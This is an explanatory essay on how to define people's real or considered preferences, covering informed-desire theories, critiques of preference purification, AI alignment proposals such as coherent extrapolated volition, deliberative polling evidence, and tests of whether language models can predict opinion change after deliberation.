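Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought this respected preference autonomy, because the standard for correcting a person's wants is still that person's own deeper wants.

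In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for correcting desires. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the facts that bear on a desire, and reasons about them without errors of logic. Nobody may influence the person with praise, blame or claims about what is worthwhile. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. Suppose a man has never considered nursing because his uncles used to mock male nurses. If his aversion would fade once he had thought hard about what nurses do and why his uncles mocked them, the aversion is not rational by Brandt's test. But a desire formed early enough might survive any number of facts, so someone brought up to expect very little could go through the whole procedure and still expect very little.

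A well-informed person also needs different things from an ignorant one. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know, so they wouldn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an advisor. In his view, what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want you to want, given your actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie wouldn't need a drink himself, but he would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

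William Connolly, a political theorist writing in the 1970s, wanted a definition of interests that people could use in arguments about policy. He proposed that one policy is more in your real interest than another if, after experiencing the results of both, you would choose the results of the first for yourself. This definition relies on experience instead of a list of facts, and it makes the person affected the judge. It is hard to apply because nobody can live through the same period under both policies.

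People can at least try some alternatives in turn before they commit themselves. Elster considers a policy of letting them do so, but he worries about taking it too far. If children spent every second year in the countryside, they would be better informed when they grew up and chose between town and country, but he thinks they would have less character. The experience meant to reveal their preferences would also have made them different people.

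### Could anyone know that much?

David Sobel developed this worry into a set of objections in 1994. As crazy88 and their co-author summarise it, his argument starts from the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who became a nun after twenty years in the army would not experience convent life as a woman who entered at eighteen would.

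If an informed advisor samples lives one after another, the order could therefore affect the verdict. Three lives can be sampled in six orders, and the idea of full information doesn't determine which order is right. Sobel considers wiping the advisor's memory after each life, so that it doesn't affect how the next is experienced, and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from the outside may be very unlike having lived it, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad.

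Sobel also doubts that there would be a single advisor. A person's outlook changes with age, so the informed version of you at thirty may disagree with the informed version at sixty. An advisor who was used to a vastly better mind might also see your ordinary life much as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objections concern the advisor's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, uses the example of a tactless woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel, but the woman has little empathy herself, so she may not care what such an advisor wants for her. Rosati also doubts that an ideal advisor is even possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity from the inside, the advisor would have to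 be so adaptable that she had no settled personality left with which to prefer one to the other.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. The objections also apply only to advisors who know everything about the options, so they don't rule out a theory on which a person's interest is what she would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's further objection that these theories tie people to their current motives, when they may have ideals about becoming someone different. Beaulieu counts those ideals among a person's current motives, so her informed self would start from them too. The tactless woman's advisor can then speak for her if she already wishes to be kinder.

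Fumagalli drops the requirement of full information and defends informed preferences, which a person can actually form from accurate information and careful judgment. How much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice. The theory loses some of its original appeal, because somebody has to decide what counts as enough, and their values will affect that decision. The change still seems worthwhile. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest for choices between whole lives and much weaker when a person is missing one fact, as with the bleach drinker, who doesn't need to sample anything to know what they would want if better informed.

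### Is there a true preference underneath?

Experiments show that people's choices often depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one, students who had just been given a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. In a related project, many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification", and the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to it.

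In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this project assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his real preference, we are supposed to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake tastes and what it does to the body, but these facts may not settle whether cake is better than fruit, all things considered, for someone like Joe. If they don't, SuperReasoner will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. So Joe may not be making a mistake either, and he may have no hidden preference to recover.

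Hausman replied that we can often tell what matters most to someone without assuming any inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems safe to say he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted settling for fruit. If we count only his regret at the mirror as showing what he really wants, we have already assumed the answer.

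Fumagalli responds that a theory can require preferences to be informed and consistent without assuming that a particular mental process produces them. It can also accept that some questions about a person's good have no exact answer. The economist Douglas Bernheim developed an approach in which one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with the setting, the approach leaves open which option is better, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood them. Suppose someone values a mug at anything between $3.12 and $7.12, depending on how we ask. Buying it for $2 makes her better off and buying it for $9 makes her worse off, but there may be no answer to whether buying it for $5 makes her better off.

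The two sides partly agree. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, for example, a customer who accidentally picks a more expensive tariff has surely made a mistake. Their argument is much stronger when people have to weigh one good thing against another. It also gives some support to Larry Bartels's doubts about people's preferences on spending for "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", because careful thought won't necessarily turn two conflicting attitudes into one definite preference.

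### Lists of what is good for people

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health and bodily safety, are good for everyone, even people with no hidden preference for them. If that is right, Vasanti's marriage was bad for her even while she accepted it, and the widows of Singur were badly off whatever they told the researchers. Nussbaum has proposed a list of central human capabilities, including health, bodily integrity and some control over one's surroundings, that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens.

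The obvious risk is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. Whoever writes the list may mistake the tastes of their own class or culture for everyone's needs. Even with a good list, someone has to decide how to weigh health against friendship, and people reasonably disagree about that. Nussbaum reduces the risk by asking governments to secure opportunities and let people decide what to do with them. Someone who has enough food and chooses to fast is in a very different position from someone who is starving.

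Knowing what is good for people doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. A doctor can be correct that a patient should stop smoking without being entitled to take away the cigarettes. Hausman accepts purified preferences as a way to measure welfare, but he has serious reservations about policies that exploit people's psychological quirks to steer them towards better choices. He prefers rational persuasion because it leaves people in control of their decisions.

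### Caring about more than yourself

People may misjudge what is good for them, and many of their preferences aren't about their own good at all. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and hoping that the stranger recovers. The stranger does recover, years later, but the well-wisher never hears of it. The preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that the well-wisher's life has gone any better.

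In 1977, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your opposition to it is partly sympathy, and ending it would make you feel better. If you don't feel personally worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your opposition is commitment. People can act on a commitment in ways that leave them worse off without being mistaken about their interests.

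Hausman allows for this by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people. According to Infante and colleagues, he thinks preferences are good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Many survey answers don't meet the first condition. People asked about abortion, foreign aid or the death penalty mostly say what they think is right, so their answers could be well informed and still be weak evidence of what would benefit them.

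This makes "serving someone's interests" ambiguous. In a narrow sense, a person's interest is their own welfare, but in a wider sense it also includes their aims, some of which concern other people. If the woman who opposes a carbon tax objects only to its cost, she is like the customer on the wrong tariff, and the $600 refund largely settles whether the tax is in her interest on almost any of these theories. But if she objects on principle, a representative who backed the tax to make her $200 richer would serve her narrow interest while acting against something she cares about.

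People's values deserve some scrutiny too, since a view about justice can rest on a false belief as easily as a shopping decision can. There are also values that nobody should serve. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that society should try to satisfy, even if they would survive full information and careful thought. He did so on moral grounds, arguing that we owe other people goodwill and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite.

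### Extrapolated volition

Similar ideas appeared in early discussions of what an advanced AI should try to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction but fail to help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

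Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The condition that people be more like who they wish they were resembles Railton's advisor. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also wishes he were free of hatred, his volition doesn't include the murder.

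Yudkowsky knew that such predictions can go badly wrong, and named three ways to describe how unreliable one is. Spread is the range of different things a person might end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept "the diamond is in box B" at once, but he might need years of education to understand other conclusions, and might never understand some. The greater the spread, muddle or distance, the less the AI should act on the prediction. It should also need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop something they would predictably regret.

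Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people who want to help a friend. They shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running each other's lives. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a vastly powerful AI needs different precautions, since obeying Fred's mistaken wish could be deadly. But today's chatbots seem much closer to the position of the helping friend when they help someone with a letter or a form.

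Critics have applied the objections to ideal advisors to this proposal. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. If enough learning could turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it may have replaced his wants instead of revealing them. crazy88 and their co-author reply that the proposal is a way for an AI to find out what people value, not a definition of value, so it can tolerate some errors. They also suggest a remedy for the conflicting advisors, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, with different starting ages and experiences, and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. No single version would then have to live every life. But someone would still need to choose the members, and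 the co-authors admit that the members might still look down on an ordinary life and judge it not worth living.

### From preferences to agreed standards

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between aligning an AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel finds problems with relying on any of the first five, partly because an assistant that serves one user's wishes or interests can harm other people. Values take other people into account, but people disagree about values. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair. These principles could come from widely shared ideas such as human rights, from asking what rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or from combining people's views through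 voting and discussion.

These approaches also have difficulties. People may endorse the same principle only because it is vague enough to mean something different to each of them. Choosing rules without knowing one's place in society is another imagined choice by someone unlike any real person, so Rosati could again ask why its results should bind anyone. Gabriel's approach still has an advantage over the ideal advisor, because fair rules only have to be acceptable to people and don't have to tell each person what makes a life go well.

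*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for an assistant with a single user. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choice, so their preferences change over time and conflict between settings. An assistant told to satisfy them has no obvious way to decide which ones count. It also can't safely infer them from behaviour, because without further assumptions, someone who pursues what she wants makes the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst option for herself.

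They propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, much as we expect certain things of a good nurse or lawyer. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree to the standards, which could differ between systems. An assistant that met a sensible standard would presumably tell the woman about the refund, then write the letter she asked for. It could do this without knowing which theory of her interests is true.

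A defender of preferences can fairly reply that the people negotiating the standard will each argue for what they prefer. Preferences would then still be the basis of the standard, and those with more power or patience may get more of what they want. Harsanyi's principle suggests a second worry: a standard written for everyone may suit an unusual person badly, and it needs some way to respond when she says so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that attention to the particular person is part of what makes a good assistant, and that agreement on a few duties is easier to reach than agreement on the good life. They present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and much of it still depends on who takes part in the negotiation. Low-income women who never use the chatbot would have a stake in the standard if a government department used the chatbot to find out what they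 think of the carbon tax.

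## How do opinions change when people learn and deliberate?

Some theories define a person's interests by what they would want if they were fully informed, which we can't observe directly. But researchers can survey people, give them balanced information and a weekend to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. The second set of answers is the closest thing we have to a measurement of considered judgment, and on some issues it is very different from the first.

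### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known method, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public before they have seen any material, then invite them to spend a few days together, usually a weekend. Participants get a briefing document with the best arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has checked the document for accuracy and balance.

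At the event, the organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so someone who opposes a carbon tax will probably sit with people who favour one. A moderator trained not to reveal their own opinion takes the group through the arguments on each side. The group also agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody votes or tries to reach a consensus. At the end, each person confidentially fills in the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the event, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

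Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the public would think if it had time and good conditions to consider the issue. The random sample is meant to let a few hundred people represent everyone else.

The briefing would tell the woman in the carbon-tax case about the $600 refund, and the discussion would make her explain her objection to people who don't share it. Her second answer would therefore better show whether she minds only the cost or objects on principle.

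### America in One Room

The most detailed published results come from America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. All but three completed the event. The research organisation NORC recruited them from its national panel, along with a control group of 844. In groups of about 13, the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives each party's average rating for six of them.

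| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Use taxes or other market incentives to cut emissions | 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
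| Tax capital gains at the same rate as wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |

Some of these changes are large for one weekend. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home to apply fell from 79 to 40 per cent, while their support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent. Among Democrats, support for the savings bond, which one of their own presidential candidates had proposed, fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about what such proposals would add to the national debt, and about setting one wage for places with very different costs.

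Other opinions, such as those on capital gains and the estate tax, barely changed on average, although the participants discussed tax as well.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. (They counted the trade agreement because both parties ended up on the same side.) The average distance between the parties across all 26 proposals fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, though the distance grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in clean energy. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals, so the finding applies mainly to issues where they start far apart.

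Participants also rated the other party more favorably on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats' ratings rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' from 20 to 35, while the control group's hardly changed.

### Electricity in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas required electricity companies to consider their customers' preferences when planning future supply, but most customers had given the matter little thought. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies each held a deliberative poll in which about 200 customers compared renewable energy, fossil fuels, energy efficiency and power bought from elsewhere.

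Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) report in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* that the share of participants willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The amounts were small. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that the median went from between $1 and $5 a month, depending on the company, to between $1.50 and $6.50.

The share of customers who wanted their company to pursue renewables before other options fell in many of the polls, sometimes sharply, while the share who put efficiency first rose in all of them. Participants had learned that wind and solar power could not yet meet most of the demand, and that using less electricity was cheap. They wanted more renewable energy and would pay for it, but no longer expected it to meet all of the demand. A researcher who asked only one question about renewables could have concluded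 that deliberation increased or reduced support for them, depending on the question.

Many answers did not change much. In the first three polls, 70 of 127 items about policies and their likely effects changed significantly, which is 55 per cent, not the roughly 65 per cent that Luskin and colleagues report. Between 69 and 75 per cent of customers initially called global warming a serious or somewhat serious problem, and these figures hardly changed. On a scale weighing economic growth against pollution, the average in one poll was 5.23 both before and after deliberation.

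Lehr and colleagues think people's values stayed fairly stable, while their choices between energy sources changed as they learned what each could do. There were exceptions, such as participants caring less about having the cheapest possible electricity by the end. But the pattern fits the two versions of the woman in the carbon-tax case quite well, because learning about a refund can change her view of the tax without changing what she thinks governments are for.

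The Texas evidence is less rigorous than the evidence from Dallas. None of the eight polls had a control group, and only about 8 per cent of the people the pollsters tried to reach attended. Attendees and people who only did the telephone interview differed significantly on 6 per cent of policy questions, which is about what chance would produce. But attendees knew more about electricity, and we don't know how they compared with people who never answered the telephone. The accounts also come from people with ties to the polls. Two of Lehr's co-authors helped run them, and Luskin and Fishkin's research centre received fees for the trademark on "Deliberative Polling".

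### Recent polls about AI

Deliberation is well suited to studying public opinion about AI because many people are forming their first views of it. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, and academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but wary of them in medicine and finance. During deliberation they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. A poll that only asked "Do you support or oppose AI agents in finance?" would not have recorded that condition, much as the pollster's question about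 the carbon tax leaves out the refund.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had polled 202 people across the country and 52 in Colorado about rules for AI systems that make decisions in areas such as housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

On average, opinions in such polls move less than the most striking examples suggest. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that the distance between the parties fell by an average of 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale across 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including one about chatbots.

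### Estimating informed opinion from an ordinary survey

Better-informed people would not necessarily hold different opinions. Some political scientists argue that voters do well enough with shortcuts, such as following a group they trust, or that people's mistakes cancel out across a large public. Larry Bartels tested these arguments in 1996 without bringing people together to deliberate. His method, which Scott Althaus later applied to opinions on policy, produces what researchers call enlightened preferences.

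Researchers compare the opinions of informed and uninformed people with similar backgrounds, then use the differences to predict what everyone would say if they were informed. This requires a survey that records opinions, demographic details and some measure of knowledge. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how much each person knew about politics, while Althaus used factual questions.

Here is an invented example with two income groups of equal size and a carbon tax that comes with a refund.

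| Group | Know about the refund | Support among those who know | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Higher income | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Among people on lower incomes, overall support is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30, or 36 per cent. Among those on higher incomes it is 46 per cent, so an ordinary poll would find 41 per cent of the public in favour. To estimate enlightened support, we give everyone the opinions of the informed people in their own group:

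enlightened support = sum over groups of (group's share of the public × support among its informed members)

This comes to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50, or 55 per cent, so the majority has switched sides. Polling only the people who already know about the refund would give 52.5 per cent, because three-quarters of them have higher incomes. Adjusting for background is meant to keep the result from reflecting only the kinds of people who tend to be informed. Real studies do this with a regression, a statistical model that accounts for many characteristics at once and for differences in how much knowledge affects people's opinions. The researcher then uses the model to predict what opinions would be if everyone had the highest level of knowledge.

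Bartels studied the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 and estimated that full information would have changed the typical voter's probability of choosing a candidate by about 10 percentage points. Many of these changes would have cancelled out across voters, but incumbent presidents still did about 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate.

The calculation relies on the strong assumption that, within a group, informed and uninformed people differ in nothing else that affects their opinion. For example, people on low incomes who know about the refund may have found out because they already cared about the climate and read the news about it. Their support would then partly explain their knowledge, rather than the other way round.

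If only half of each gap in support between the informed and the uninformed comes from knowing about the refund, then informing everyone would raise support among the previously uninformed to 45 per cent in both groups. Overall support would rise to 48 per cent, and the tax would still lose. We cannot tell from the survey whether 48 or 55 per cent is the better estimate.

Martin Gilens avoided part of this problem in 2001 by randomly choosing who was given certain facts, so prior interest can't explain the differences he found. Americans who were told that crime had been falling were less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those who were told how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid were less supportive of cutting it. Gilens also showed that general political knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing the relevant fact. Someone who can name every cabinet member may not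 have heard of the refund, so a method based on general knowledge may miss the kind of change that matters in her case.

### Do groups drive people to extremes?

A deliberative poll deals with the problem differently, by informing the same people whose opinions it measured before. But they learn in a group, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that people who discuss an issue together tend to end up at a more extreme point on the side they already favoured. He calls this the law of group polarisation. It happens because people hear more arguments for that side and want to fit in with the others.

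In a 2005 experiment, Sunstein and two colleagues put people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that the deliberative poll removes both causes. Random assignment and a balanced briefing supply arguments from both sides, and confidential questionnaires leave people free to disagree with their group. The Dallas results support this for the parties as a whole. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn later studied the small groups in about twenty deliberative polls and found that they did not routinely become more uniform, move towards extremes or adopt the views of their better-off members.

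These findings don't really contradict Sunstein's, because the Colorado groups were like-minded by design. But together they mean that what people would think after discussing an issue depends on who takes part in the discussion. To predict the woman's considered judgment, a model would have to assume who she discussed the issue with.

### Who writes the briefing?

It would also have to assume a particular briefing. A briefing that mentions the $600 refund but not that it arrives once a year could win over people who will struggle with their heating bills in January, even if every sentence in it is true.

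The usual safeguard is an advisory committee. In Texas, the committees included consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users, and each produced a document that all its members could accept as fair. Such committees protect well against slanted claims, because some member has a reason to object to each one, but less well against omissions that none of the members care about.

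The topics organisers leave out do seem to affect how opinions change. In the first three Texas polls, the materials and the experts barely mentioned competition between electricity companies, yet support for it fell, in the largest case from 0.58 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time of the other five polls, deregulation had become a live political issue and participants discussed it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, mostly by too little to be significant. The early drop was apparently a side effect of learning about other topics.

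The direction of the changes gives some reassurance about bias. In Dallas, participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which would be odd if the organisers were pushing one party's programme, though they could still have presented individual issues badly. The eight Texas polls used 231 different experts, none of whom appeared at all eight. Where the first three polls asked the same questions, no question showed significant shifts in opposite directions, so a few persuasive speakers probably don't explain the results.

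### Is it the reading or the talking?

Fishkin and colleagues say that in studies that separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. One of these, a 2010 study by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, examined a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. The researchers randomly varied which of two local issues people discussed first and surveyed them halfway through. Discussion clearly changed opinions on how towns should share tax revenue, but had much less effect on opinions about expanding the airport, which residents had already been arguing about for years.

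In 2012, David Sanders tested five possible explanations for why opinions had shifted in a deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union, but none accounted for much of the change.

The Texas data are mixed too. People who knew more at the end had moved further than others towards wanting a mix of energy sources. But participants as a whole had also become keener on new fossil fuel plants, and there the people who knew most had moved less. Knowledge made no clear difference to changes in support for renewables or efficiency. (Participants didn't learn everything they were supposed to, either. In one poll, the share who knew which type of customer uses the most electricity fell from 53 to 40 per cent.)

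The evidence that a deliberative event as a whole changes opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any account of how it does so. This matters when we call the resulting opinions "considered", because the word suggests that people changed their minds by weighing good reasons. A before-and-after survey can show that their opinions changed, but not why.

### Do the changes last?

Opinions mostly don't change when people learn and deliberate. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues went back to the America in One Room participants ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

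| Issue | Before | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

On immigration, less than a third of the change was left. Health care kept more of its small shift, but once the researchers compared participants with the control group, the lasting effect on policy opinions appeared to wash out altogether. The warmer feelings towards the other party had faded as well. (In Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a case for using AI to help far more people deliberate, the same study appears as evidence that deliberation reduces hostility between parties "with persistent effects". It found a reversion.)

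Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method, because a deliberative poll collects the public's recommendation while the arguments are fresh, and people naturally drift back afterwards to their usual friends and news sources. This is a fair reply, since a jury's verdict still stands after the jurors forget the evidence. But it helps less if the aim is to know what a particular person wants over the years, because then we need a reason to prefer her opinion at the end of the poll to the one she had the following summer. Her opinion may have changed because she forgot the good arguments or because she had time to notice what was wrong with them.

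Deliberation apparently had a lasting effect on voting intentions. Shortly before the 2020 election, 60 per cent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 45 and 41 per cent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and had more confidence in their own views. Part of the difference was probably there from the start, since the participants began about a third of a point more liberal than the control group and included slightly fewer Republicans. To account for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how each participant would vote from their initial views and background. Participants near the middle of the policy scale still favoured Biden more than predicted. The effect may well be real, but it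 is hard to say how large it was.

One of the Texas companies also surveyed its participants more than a year later, when critics challenged its plan to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills for a wind farm. The participants still found the charge acceptable. However, the company had just given them information about the project, so this shows that they would support wind power when reminded of the case for it, not that they had held the opinion in the meantime.

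### Matching the first survey and missing the second

Where opinions move, a model that matches the first survey exactly has to miss the second. Take the Republicans in Dallas and the proposal about undocumented immigrants. A model that put 79 per cent of its probability on support would match their first answers perfectly. Measured against their second answers, with everyone who did not support the proposal counted together, its OpinionQA score would be 0.61. With two options, the limit is

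score before + score after ≤ 2 − shift

where the shift is the change in the share who support the proposal, here 0.39. A model can split the difference and score about 0.8 both times, but it can't do well on both.

On capital gains tax, the same model would lose almost nothing. A survey match is therefore a reasonable guide to a group's considered judgment on some issues and a terrible one on others, and the first survey doesn't say which are which. Few people would have guessed in advance that Democrats would abandon the savings bond and keep their view of the estate tax. (Whether models can predict such changes is the subject of the next section.)

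Even a model that matched the second survey perfectly would describe only groups. Democrats' average rating of the capital gains proposal held steady, but individual ratings moved a good deal. Those who had given it a 10 gave it 7.8 on average after deliberating, so other Democrats must have raised their ratings. Some of this is ordinary noise in people's answers, but it shows that an average is a poor guide to any one person's views. If support for the carbon tax among low-income women rose from 36 to 55 per cent over a weekend, we still wouldn't know whether a particular low-income woman would change her mind unless she attended or someone asked her.

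Her considered judgment would also not be the same as her interest. People in a deliberative poll judge what the country should do, and those with the most at stake may not be taking part. America in One Room recruited registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in discussing whether they should have to leave, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A parent on a low income might have listened to the arguments about the national debt and turned against the savings bond. That could be a sensible view of public spending, but it wouldn't be good evidence that her own child is better off without the money.

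## Can a model work out what people would think after deliberating?

A person's considered judgment is still usually a better guide to her interests than an answer she gives before hearing about the refund. But a deliberative poll takes several days of a few hundred people's time, so nobody can hold one on every question. A language model might take less of people's time, either by predicting what the woman in the carbon-tax case would think after a weekend of discussion, or by discussing the tax with her and letting her reach her own conclusion.

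Predicting what people would think after deliberating is the more popular approach, but it is harder than it looks. A model can accurately predict what Republicans say about immigration and still be bad at predicting what would change their minds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that, in experiments generally, simulated answers can look realistic and still be a bad guide to what an intervention would do.

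### Giving the briefing to simulated participants

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested models' predictions on America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas. They built a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 facts such as party, age, income and state. The model answered survey questions with a number from 0 to 10. Then they added briefing text to the same persona and question and asked again, without showing the model its first answer. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas. Four other models answered 20 questions each, three of them for only 100 personas. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and in the main tests they answered without reasoning step by step.

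The main results come from five questions about people on the other side of politics ("those people"), such as whether they "just don't know enough".

| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile, while people's became less hostile. Three models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

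The overshoot is smaller than it appears. Four of the five statements are unkind, but the fifth credits "those people" with good reasons for their views. Participants agreed with it much more after deliberating, by 1.01 points, and the −0.21 counts that as a rise in hostility. With the sign of that item reversed, the human change is

(−0.01 − 0.30 − 1.41 − 1.01 − 0.35) / 5 = −0.62

The same correction gives −1.31 for Gemini, which is about twice the human change, and +0.53 for GPT-5.1, which still moved the wrong way.

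The wording caused trouble as well, because the prompt didn't tell the models who "those people" were. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party, GPT-5.1's shift dropped to +0.24 and Gemini's to −0.34. (These figures leave out Independents.)

The most useful experiment replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility toward Republicans still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Those articles give no reason to think better of Republicans, so some of the change must come from the presence of any text at all. Relative to that baseline, the political content lowered Gemini's hostility by only 0.61 of the 1.36 points it fell after the briefing, and raised GPT-5.1's by 1.25. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed Gemini's entire drop to the briefing's arguments.

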